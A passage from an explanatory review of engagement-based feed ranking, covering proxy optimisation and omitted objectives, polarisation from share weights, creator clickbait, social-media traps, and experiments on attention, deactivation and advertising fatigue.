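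*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured tails for models that score chatbot answers and found results consistent with light tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring tails in real applications as future work.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

An objective can also fail because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a recommender whose designer cares about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is their sum. To represent limited attention and screen space, the example requires the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. The recommender's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

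The following numbers use that formula with an invented starting point, and assume that no amount can fall below zero.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective increases with each row of the table, but utility increases only through the third row and ends below its starting value.

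Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the optimisation settles at some point, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at the lowest value it can take. This happens because the optimiser can give up a little of any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources for one the objective includes. The second is that optimising any fixed objective that omits even one attribute, however many it includes, eventually brings total utility below any given level. This holds if pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

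The proof makes several assumptions that fit a real feed unevenly:

- **Limited resources.** People have only so many hours, so this holds in the long run. But a badly sorted feed may leave room to improve everything at once, and a good guide to taps can earn clicks and teach something.
- **Complete optimisation.** The optimiser must get as close as possible to the best achievable score. Real engineers tune a limited set of parameters and can rank only the posts that exist.
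- **A fixed objective.** This fails, because companies change their weights routinely.
- **An objective blind to what it omits.** This is partly false, since "see less" predictions and retention targets carry some information about users' displeasure.
- **Room to fall.** A user can leave, which limits her own loss. A voter who has never opened the app cannot protect himself in this way, so the theorem is more worrying for effects on bystanders.

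NeurIPS's published summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was favourable overall but included a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. That concern seems right for the paper's claim of unlimited loss. The weaker conclusion, that optimising an incomplete objective will eventually sacrifice what the objective omits, requires far fewer assumptions.

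*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a society whose members either cooperate or cheat, with a recommender that suggests new contacts. People want a new contact when their current one cheats, so recommending cheaters keeps demand for recommendations high until everybody cheats. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement usually produced worse outcomes than those trained to increase cooperation.

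### Three remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. In the heavy-tailed example, a platform would do better by showing a random post that scores between 2 and 4 than by showing the highest-scoring one. Thomas and Uminsky discuss a proposal of this type, the "quantilizer", which gives up some expected benefit and needs a safe set of options to draw from.

It is much harder to say where to stop. For a bounded goal and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction of items than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. Explore, which keeps roughly the top-ranked hundred of several thousand posts, would be well past the limit at any realistic correlation. But in an example where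 the goal also had a power-law tail, the harm began only at about one item in four million, while the formula would put the limit near one in 256. Changing the assumption about how the worth of posts is distributed therefore moved the safe limit by a factor of about 16,000.

A second remedy is to revise the objective as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the objective should contain the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. At the start of their example above, those are revenue and quality, which yield more than three times as much as diversity and well-being. By the third row all four yield the same amount, and the designer should stop or change the objective. Improvement is guaranteed only if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with people's ability to respond. If it may waste resources, the only safe policy is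 to switch it off at once. Someone also has to observe the attributes the objective omits, and a company that retunes its weights to raise retention is only using one proxy to correct another.

The third remedy is to add the omitted attributes to the objective, or at least hold them constant. If a platform could hold all of them constant, any gain in the objective would be a real gain. Explore's engineers do something similar when they limit how far other metrics may fall during tuning, but this protects only what they measure. Extra measures of the same goal also help if their errors are independent. In the normal model, averaging four such measures raises the expected worth of a post with score m from m/2 to 4m/5.

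Thomas and Uminsky recommend using many metrics without reducing them to a single score, partly because several are harder to game than one. A feed must still combine them somehow to decide which post goes first, but it doesn't have to add them up. In a weighted sum, one very large error can put a post at the top. Requiring a decent score on every measure would prevent that.

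## How do creators, rival platforms and users respond to the metric?

In January 2018 Facebook changed the weights that order its main feed, with the stated aim of increasing "meaningful social interactions". *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) describes the update as a large increase in the weight on shares and reactions. Facebook also multiplied the contribution of people outside a user's circle of friends by 0.3 to 0.5, so friends' activity counted for more. The idea was reasonable on its face, since most people would rather hear from a friend than scroll past strangers' posts.

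Engineers can fit new ranking weights only to data they collected under the old ones. Once users and creators respond to the new weights, those data no longer describe the feed accurately.

Cunningham and colleagues report that several leaked Facebook analyses found that highly engaging posts about politics and health were of low quality. A 2020 internal analysis compared posts' reach with users' answers about whether the posts were good or bad for the world. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, "bad" answers were more common than average and "good" answers less common. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to move political posts up the feed. Two other platforms at a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said they also use modified rules to rank political and health posts.

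In 2021 Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, published a defence of the company's systems. Germano and colleagues cite it as a claim that recommendation algorithms are ideologically impartial. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't address the problem that a formula can treat left and right alike and still favour the extremes of both.

### How a weight on sharing changes what people read

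Germano and colleagues built a model of this effect in which people want to know some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with an imperfect impression of it, and each news item contains an imperfect report. The impressions and reports are each spread around the truth in a bell curve. Before clicking, a person can see only which side an item is on, and most people prefer their own side. They are also more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

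After reading an item, some people "highlight" it, meaning that they like, share or otherwise endorse it. They do so only if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views are more likely to highlight. In the simplest version of the formula, nobody exactly at the centre, where the truth lies, highlights anything, compared with 39% of people one standard deviation away and 86% of people two standard deviations away. Few people are that far out, so the largest number of highlighters are about 1.2 standard deviations from the truth, on either side.

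The platform ranks items by popularity:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

Here η is the weight on a highlight. When η is zero, people's clicks cluster around the truth. As it rises, items that please the highlighters move up the ranking, other people click on them because they are near the top, and those clicks push the items higher still. In a simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items people read from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, so a platform that maximizes only engagement would choose a high weight. A weight of 100 is extreme, although X's 2026 code gives a predicted link copy fifty times the weight of a predicted click.

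In this model, the available posts stay the same and nobody changes their mind, so the damage comes entirely from the order in which the posts are shown.

The result reverses if everyone is equally likely to highlight. Most people are near the truth, so giving highlights more weight pushes accurate items up the ranking, and both misinformation and polarisation fall. Germano and colleagues think this case fits entertainment, sport and travel, because earlier Facebook data showed that extreme users dominated the sharing of political news but not of lighter material. If they are right, using one weight for all subjects is a mistake, and Facebook's decision to treat political posts separately was sensible.

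They also consider ranking each side's feed mainly by that side's reactions, which increases engagement and polarisation but has little effect on misinformation. They propose a tax on each highlight, which would make a high η less profitable without anyone having to judge whether posts are true. The tax would have to be selective, because by their own reasoning it would make a feed of recipes slightly worse.

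The results depend heavily on the assumption that the truth lies in the middle. In the model, errors are equally common in both directions, so moderates are right on average and extreme items are further from the facts. This describes some disputes fairly well, but in others one side is right. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change when the dividing line between the sides is far from the truth.

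The paper tests the prediction about polarisation with surveys from around the time of the 2018 update. In Italy, people who used the internet to form political opinions became 4.6 percentage points more likely than others to place themselves outside the moderate centre, from a base of 36%. The difference became significant in the third month. Their dislike of opposing parties relative to their own also grew. The paper's text puts this effect at 0.9 standard deviations, but the figures in its table imply about 0.12. In the United States, Facebook users became 4 to 7 points more likely than users of other social media to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, from a base of 19%.

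These comparisons are suggestive at best. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, and Italy held an election in the middle of the period. The estimates hold when the researchers exclude January to March 2018, but an election can also affect views after the vote. Randomised tests in 2020 found no comparable change in attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that those tests were too short, and that an experiment on a small share of users does not show what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed at once.

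### Creators choose quality and tricks together

Some creators respond to the metric by reusing popular posts instead of writing their own. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly copied posts that had already earned high engagement elsewhere.

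Search engines had the same problem in the 1990s. They ranked web pages largely by how well the words matched a query, so site owners stuffed their pages with popular keywords and hidden text. Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, class this as an adversarial case of Goodhart's law.

It would be easy to conclude that engagement ranking drives out good work. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, reach a less obvious result. In their model, creators compete to have a post shown, and each decides how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. Tricks include misleading headlines, offensive language and, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, moreishness. One version uses these formulas:

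engagement = quality + tricks

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

user's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α

γ is the cost of a trick compared with the same amount of quality, and is less than 1. t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is what a post made with no effort is worth to her. The platform shows her the most engaging post among those whose benefit to her is at least zero.

A creator competing for engagement will first add tricks, such as a lurid title, because they take little effort. Once another trick would make users refuse the post, the creator has to add quality to make up for each further trick. Quality and tricks then rise together, so the best-researched video may also have the most lurid title.

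The table applies the formulas to two creators and identical users, with t and α both set to 1. It gives averages for the post that a user sees once both creators have settled on their best strategies.

| The platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, tricks free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, tricks at half the cost of quality (γ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
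| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When two creators compete and tricks that raise engagement take no effort, ranking by engagement rewards quality as strongly as ranking by quality does. Both creators can add as many tricks as they like, so they can compete only on quality. When tricks take effort, creators put some of their effort into them and quality drops.

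Users, however, do better when posts are chosen at random than under either kind of engagement ranking. Random choice gives creators no reason to put in effort, but also no reason to annoy users. Under engagement ranking, creators make better posts but add tricks that cancel out the benefit, until users are barely willing to open them. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random choice is better for users whenever users are alike and get some benefit from a post made without effort. If they get nothing from such a post, they end up with zero benefit under both methods.

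When users differ in their tolerance for tricks, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random choice. It can do better when there are two fairly similar types of user, perhaps because a post that is just acceptable to the less tolerant type is more than acceptable to the other. When there are many distinct types, each creator aims at one of them, can expect to win only a small audience, and invests little in quality. In one such case, a platform that ranked by engagement got less engagement than it would have by ranking on quality. This could not happen with a fixed set of posts. It happens here because the metric changes what creators make, an effect that a two-week launch test would be unlikely to reveal.

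Based on the effect of γ, Immorlica and colleagues encourage platforms to release their ranking code, as Twitter did in 2023. If creators have to spend effort working out the formula, publishing it makes tricks easier and so should raise quality. The recommendation may call for some caution, because in the table's example, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0 raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67 but reduces the user's benefit from 0.08 to 0.

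The evidence for the model is thin. Immorlica and colleagues used survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users, treating an author's anger as a trick and the number of likes as a sign of quality. The two were weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may show only that angry tweets get more likes.

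The model may also understate the harm of clickbait, because it assumes users know what a post is worth before they open it. Misleading headlines work because users don't know this. If users could be fooled, creators would have less need to add quality, and a user's benefit could fall below zero. The model also overstates how calculating most people who post are in competing for an audience, so it fits professional creators best.

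### Why people stay when they would rather everyone left

Users who get little from a platform that ranks by engagement may leave it. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that this kind of ranking may fail to retain people in the long run, especially where platforms compete. But people also use a platform because others do, which makes leaving hard even for someone who gets little from it.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 students at American colleges to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The payment rules were designed so that each student did best by answering honestly.

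The researchers first asked each student how much they would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. Next, they asked the same question but told the student to assume that all participating students at the same university would be paid to leave too. Finally, they asked whether the student wanted all participants to leave, including themselves, and whether the student would pay for this or demand payment. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university.

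| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment users need when other participants are leaving too | $40 | $36 |
| What users would pay for all participants to leave | $28 | $10 |
| What students without an account would pay for all participants to leave | $67 | $39 |
| Users for whom the platform's existence is a net loss | 64% | 48% |

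The first row is the usual measure of what a product is worth to its customers, and it is high for TikTok. The third row has the opposite sign. Both can be true because the first compares staying with leaving alone, while the third compares it with everyone leaving. The average user is $28 worse off when everyone is on TikTok than when all participants on campus have left. A user who leaves alone loses another $59, and so is $87 worse off. Staying is therefore the sensible choice for each student, although the average student would pay to have everyone leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Unlike the overrun in Kleinberg's model, it doesn't require weakness of will. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

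To test whether students simply enjoyed voting against technology companies, the researchers ran the same procedure for navigation and map apps, where one person's use hardly affects anyone else. The students placed a large positive value on keeping these apps. Another concern is that the students did not believe the mass deactivation would happen. On average they gave the Instagram deactivation a 45% chance, and those who thought it more likely put a lower value on the platform's existence.

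The signs of these estimates deserve more confidence than the exact amounts, because the participants were students, the period was four weeks, and a campus is only part of anyone's network. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a 2024 version of the paper estimated that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off. The published version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), has the same title and keeps the central result that the value is positive by the standard measure but negative after allowing for the effect on non-users.

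Retention is a weaker measure than executives take it to be. The user in Kleinberg's model quits once her visits leave her worse off, but a user in a trap keeps coming because leaving while others stay would be worse for her than staying. The count of daily active users therefore stays high, but it is weak evidence of whether those users are glad the platform exists.

### What happens to a platform that softens its metric alone

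Bursztyn and colleagues did not vary how TikTok or Instagram ranked posts, so their experiment offers only indirect evidence about a gentler metric, and that evidence can support opposite conclusions.

If one platform gives less weight to whatever keeps people scrolling and its rivals do not, its users are likely to spend some of the time they save on those rivals, as people did when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts. If friends move together, the first platform becomes less useful to everyone who remains. Creators who post the same video on several platforms also have little reason to remove a lurid title just because one platform has stopped rewarding it. The first platform would then lose users' time without getting the better videos that the change was supposed to bring.

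A platform whose average user would have to be paid $59 to stay away for four weeks can probably become a little less engaging without losing many users. People who stay because their friends are there will not leave over a change in how heavily comments are weighted. Any loss of watch time may also be temporary, as it was when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos and watch time recovered within months. A large platform can therefore act without its rivals more easily than its executives might claim, though this is harder for a small platform that is still trying to attract people's friends.

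Even a successful reform might not free anyone from the trap. If a kinder feed brings more people back each day, a student who would prefer that nobody used the platform has more reason to feel left out when she stays away. She gains overall only if the feed improves by more than the pressure to join it grows, and the experiment cannot settle whether it does.

### Users who train the feed

Users who stay can try to change what they see. Many people know that their feed learns from their behavior, and some scroll quickly past a post they would enjoy because they don't want more like it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyzes when this is worth doing.

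As in Kleinberg's model, the user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. In this model, the reflective side decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive side decides how long to stay with it. For example, a person wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She gets more from the calm music, but once she starts playing the singer, she listens for longer. The service aims for long listening sessions. It has no direct information about what she wants that day, so it starts from how its users generally behave and updates its estimate as she accepts or refuses each suggestion.

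The recommender will switch from the singer to calm music only if she refuses him often enough that suggesting him leads to less listening than suggesting calm music. If she listens to him for ten songs at a time and to calm music for five, she must accept him less than half the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some pleasure now in return for better suggestions later.

If people like her make up a large enough share of users, this costs her nothing, because the service can infer their habits from its data and will start with calm music. If they are too rare, she has to teach it herself. That is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Let B be the benefit she gets from the calm music and A the smaller benefit she gets from the singer. The number of future suggestions that she takes into account must exceed the critical horizon:

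critical horizon = B / (B − A)

If she is less far-sighted than this, her best strategy is to accept the singer every time. The service then keeps suggesting him, so she has in effect adapted to the service's goal instead of the service adapting to hers.

Shirali then adds a button that lets her show disinterest at a small cost c, such as the bother of an extra click. Let s be the time she spends on calm music divided by the time she spends on the singer, which is one half in this example. The critical horizon becomes:

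(B − sA + c) / (B − A)

The button helps because she no longer has to avoid the singer to signal her preference. She can press it and still listen now and then. The next table uses invented values, with B = 10, s = 0.5 and c = 0.5.

| Benefit from the tempting item (A) | Critical horizon without button | With button |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.25 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 11.5 |

A user needs almost no foresight to train the feed when the tempting item is nearly worthless, and the most when it is almost as good as what she came for. Each wrong suggestion then does her little harm, but the small losses add up over every session in which she doesn't bother to refuse. The button is also most useful in this case, and cuts the horizon by more than 40% in the last row.

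"Not interested" buttons are the obvious real counterpart, and X gives them a large negative weight, which is consistent with treating them as strong evidence. But the users in Shirali's model know exactly what each item is worth to them, and the service knows their strategy and responds to it perfectly. Real users have to guess whether a refusal had any effect, and may reasonably stop pressing the button if they see no change after two tries. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often make little use of such controls, but that when they do, the signals agree well with survey answers.

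Strategic behaviour also distorts the platform's data. When a user skips a song she likes in order to protect her working hours, the skip reflects her plans much more than her taste. If the platform uses it to predict what she wants on a Saturday night, or what similar people want, the prediction will be wrong. Models trained on ordinary clicks already treat impulses as preferences, and if many users behaved strategically, models would also treat deliberate skips as dislike.

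## What does engagement ranking do to people's attention and time?

A user who skips a favourite singer to protect her working hours cares about how long she listens and how long she would approve of listening if she planned the day in advance. She may also worry about her ability to concentrate, which could decline even if she were content with every hour she spent. People tend to call all three "attention", but the evidence for each is very different.

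The comparisons with chronological feeds have shown that ranking increases the time people spend on a platform. Researchers have mostly studied regret and concentration by changing whether people could use an app, or how much they used it, without changing the ranking.

### How much use would people choose in advance?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021) reports a three-month experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The paper defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use an app more than they would have chosen beforehand.

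To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The reduction partly persisted after the payments stopped, which is good evidence of habit. The group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that.

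Participants predicted this persistence accurately but barely acted on it. They knew about the payments three weeks in advance, so someone who took habit into account would have cut down early to make the paid weeks easier. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for such a person, and may have been zero.

To measure self-control, the researchers let a random group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override the limit immediately. Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

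This is better evidence of regret than a survey answer, because people gave something up to follow their own plan. They were also willing to pay for the tool, but only $4.20 on average for three weeks. At 22 minutes of use avoided per day, that is about 55 cents an hour.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, which is more than either of these reductions in use might suggest. They get from 22 minutes to 48 with a model in which each day's excess use strengthens the habit and so adds to later use. The estimate depends on assumptions about how fast habits fade and how demand responds to incentives, but most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger figure. The 31% is a share of use that includes YouTube and everything participants did in a web browser, though people often quote it as a share of social media use.

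In a policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) show that the time self-control problems add varies widely around the average of 48 minutes a day. These problems add less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

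Under simplifying assumptions, the brief also estimates that the excess costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $80 a year, and all American users $20.3 billion a year. It cites other estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, so a person can waste an hour a day on an app and still be better off for having it. These figures leave out the pressure that users put on one another to join. When Bursztyn and colleagues accounted for that pressure in their study of American students, the estimated value of TikTok became negative.

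Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the user with two decision-making systems assumes that people correctly foresee how long they will stay. Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by only 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. The assumption is therefore more realistic than it looks, at least for people who, like these participants, have just seen a record of their past use.

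The estimates may be too high or too low for ordinary users. The researchers walked participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect that just offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. But the estimated effect of self-control problems rises when they reweight the sample to resemble the American population. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short video, so its figures may not apply to feeds of fifteen-second clips.

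### Where the time goes when people leave

A person who regrets 48 minutes a day might get them back by quitting. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the largest experiment of its kind, run with Meta before the 2020 American election. A random 27% of participants were offered $150 to deactivate their account for six weeks. The rest received $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so everyone went through the same process and the comparison covers the following five weeks.

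| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Change in daily use of that app | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Change in daily use of all phone apps | −9 minutes | No significant change |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| New percentile of a user who started at the 50th | 52.4 | 51.6 |

People who spent less time on Facebook moved about three quarters of the saved time to other apps, and those who spent less time on Instagram moved all of it. App tracking covered only about a quarter of the participants, but it is much more reliable than the self-reports in earlier studies, which had suggested a larger shift to offline activities.

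The measure of emotional state combines three questions about how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Averaged over both apps and all three questions, the improvements are small, equivalent to about 4 people in 100 answering that they "often" feel happy instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is statistically significant, but the Instagram effect is not once the researchers allow for the many other outcomes they tested.

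An earlier experiment by some of the same economists, published in 2020, randomised 2,897 people and found that four weeks without Facebook improved a broader index of well-being by 0.09 SD. The two results are similar enough to suggest a real but modest benefit. People in the later study mostly moved to other apps, so Allcott and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to differences between the apps rather than to extra time offline.

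Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and people willing to give up Facebook for $25 a week may be those who get the least from it. The experiment also removed only one app from one person at a time, so, like the chronological-feed tests, it does not measure network effects.

### Does heavy use weaken concentration?

People paid to cut down in the 2020 study said they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. Their reported happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. Concentration is therefore the most promising place to look for an effect, but these people knew they had cut down and may have expected to feel more focused.

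Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, measured attention with a test instead. They recruited 467 people who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. A random half began the block immediately, and the rest began two weeks later. Everyone took a computer test of sustained attention at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. The test measures how accurately a person keeps responding to a long series of gradually changing images.

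The first group improved during its two weeks without mobile internet, and the waiting group improved only during its own turn. Across both groups, the average gain was 0.23 times the standard deviation of people's changes (dz = 0.23). Castelo and colleagues compare this gain to reversing ten years of ageing, or a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and those with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

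A dz of 0.23 is not the same as 0.23 SD in the sense used for the deactivation studies. To convert it, one needs the correlation r between a person's two test scores:

effect in ordinary SD = dz × √(2(1 − r))

If r were 0.7, for instance, the gain would be about 0.18 SD. That would still be larger than the effects of leaving Facebook on mood, although the treatment was far more drastic.

Only 266 of the 467 participants set up the app, and only 119 left the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The main analysis rightly includes all 313 people who took all three rounds of measurements, whether or not they complied. Their average gain of 0.23 is hard to explain. Those who complied gained 0.26, but they were at most 38% of the people in the analysis, so if the block had helped only them, the average gain would have been about 0.10.

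Partial compliance may explain much of the difference, since average screen time in the first group fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. Effort may also explain some of it, because people who have just committed to two weeks offline may try harder on an attention test. Practice is a less likely explanation, since the waiting group took the test twice without improving.

The study's main evidence is the comparison between its two groups, which is worth repeating in a larger study with better compliance. The study also found that 91% of participants improved on at least one of attention, mental health and well-being, but this is weak evidence of an effect. If each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, independently of the others, 87.5% of people would be expected to improve on at least one.

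Even a perfect replication would leave the role of feeds uncertain, because the block removed email, maps, news and games along with social media. Participants also slept slightly more and spent more time exercising, outdoors and with other people, and any of these changes could improve attention.

### Short video and the limits of correlation

The more alarming claims about concentration concern short video, and they rest on correlations. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis, averaged the results of 71 studies with 98,299 participants. Heavier use of short video was correlated with poorer attention (−0.38) and with poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (−0.41). The link with memory was weak, and there was none with reasoning.

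A correlation of −0.38 means that differences in use can statistically account for about 14% of the differences in attention, which is a fairly strong link in psychology. But 87% of the studies were correlational and the others compared existing groups, so we cannot tell from the average whether short videos weaken attention, people who struggle to concentrate prefer short videos, or both. The overall estimate for cognition also comes from only 14 of the studies, so it does not cover all 98,299 people. Only about a tenth of the studies in the review controlled for other social media use.

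The link between use and cognition also depends on how the studies measured use. According to Silicon Canals, cognition was only weakly linked to viewing time but much more strongly linked to scores on addiction-style questionnaires. That should lower our confidence that viewing time itself causes the harm. Such questionnaires measure whether people find it hard to stop, and people with poor inhibitory control have that difficulty with many activities. Part of the correlation may therefore come from measuring nearly the same trait twice.

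Nguyen and colleagues mention that Lin and co-workers did both kinds of study. In 2024, Lin's team found that heavier viewers had poorer sustained attention, but their long-term experiment found no significant change after people watched short videos. One null result does not settle the matter, since an experiment may be too small or too brief to detect slow damage. But the current evidence that short video causes a lasting loss of concentration is weak, and far weaker than the size of the correlations suggests.

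In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, the philosophers Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue that directing attention well is a skill, which people develop through practice and which their tools shape. A good friend, for example, learns to notice when someone is depressed and when to leave them alone. A laboratory test would probably miss problems with this skill, because a person could score perfectly on a test of sustained attention and still attend to the wrong things, or to the right things for too short a time. If a recommender increasingly chooses what people attend to, they may get less practice at choosing for themselves. This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here measured it.

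### What these studies imply about ranking

The limit-setting experiment, the deactivation experiments and the internet-blocking trial all support causal claims about use or access, because researchers randomised these. Someone who leaves Instagram gives up her friends' photographs, the notifications, the advertisements and the ranking all at once, so the result cannot show how much of the harm or benefit comes from the order of posts.

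In 2020, ranking added perhaps a fifth to a quarter to time on Facebook, and self-control problems accounted for 31% of the use that the limit-setting experiment tracked. Even together, these estimates don't indicate whether the minutes that ranking adds are largely ones people regret, or ones they value because a well-ordered feed contains more of what they came for.

An experiment could test whether the extra time people spend on engagement-ranked feeds reflects self-control problems or enjoyment. It would randomly assign users to an engagement-ranked feed or a different one, and give a random half of each group the tool for setting limits. If people with the engagement-ranked feed set stricter limits and cut their use by more as a result, the ranking would be adding to their self-control problems. If the limits were similar, the extra time would look more like enjoyment.

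Allcott and colleagues' brief proposes a similar test for any design feature. They call a feature addictive if people use it but would choose in advance to be without it, and merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds increase time spent, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Allcott and colleagues say more work on this distinction would help policy and litigation. That seems right, because courts have begun to rule on "addictive" features with little evidence of this type.

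The deactivation results, like the experiment that hid toxic posts, suggest that when people spend less time on one platform, they tend to spend the saved time on others. A gentler ranking on a single app will therefore probably free little time for sleep or study. The app's users might still benefit, because they could see better content.

### When a firm uses up the attention it sells

Advertising provides better evidence of an objective's long-run effects, because a company itself loses money when it wears out its users' attention to ads. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this loss in its search results.

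An ordinary two-week test is misleading here because it misses slower changes in users' behavior. If Google shows more advertisements, clicks on them rise immediately, but over the following months users may learn that the advertisements are rarely worth looking at. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change raises clicks by 10% at first, which the test would record as a clear success, but later makes users 12% less likely to click. Clicks end up at 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of their original level, a loss of about 3%.

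To isolate what users had learned, Google's researchers showed a random group a different set or number of advertisements from a comparison group for a long period. They then showed both groups the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from their earlier experience. The researchers called a learned reluctance to click "ads blindness" and its opposite "sightedness". To track the learning as it happened, they also compared users with long exposure to new groups who saw the changed advertisements for only a day.

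The quality of past advertisements, including the pages they led to, drove this learning. Google used the results to build a model that predicts long-run effects from short-run measures, gave quality more weight in the auction for advertising space, and halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results. Google made that cut more than ten years ago, so it isn't evidence of how many advertisements Google shows today, but the method would work equally well for a feed.

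In a longer test, Pandora, an American internet radio service, divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and kept each at its own level of advertising for 21 months (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). The highest level was more than twice the lowest. Hours of listening fell linearly as advertisements per hour increased, and the effect at the end was about three times what a one-month experiment would have found. More advertising also led more listeners to pay for the ad-free version, so Pandora benefited from part of the apparent loss.

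Both companies had good reason to wait for the results, because Google loses revenue when searchers stop noticing advertisements and Pandora loses part of its audience when listeners switch off. A platform's accounts show no loss when a user concentrates less well at work, or regrets an evening spent on the platform but comes back the next day. A company could detect these effects with the same methods by adding tests or survey questions to a long holdout, but it would need a reason other than advertising revenue to do so.

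A more recent experiment on Facebook suggests that advertisements in a feed may bother people less. Facebook has long shown no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) asked 53,166 people, drawn from this group and from ordinary users, how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The median was about $32, with no significant difference between the two groups, and the results ruled out a difference of more than about 10%. Perhaps people scroll past these advertisements easily, or find enough useful products to make up for the interruptions. Either way, the losses at Google and Pandora cannot be assumed to apply to a social feed.

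## What does engagement ranking do to trust?

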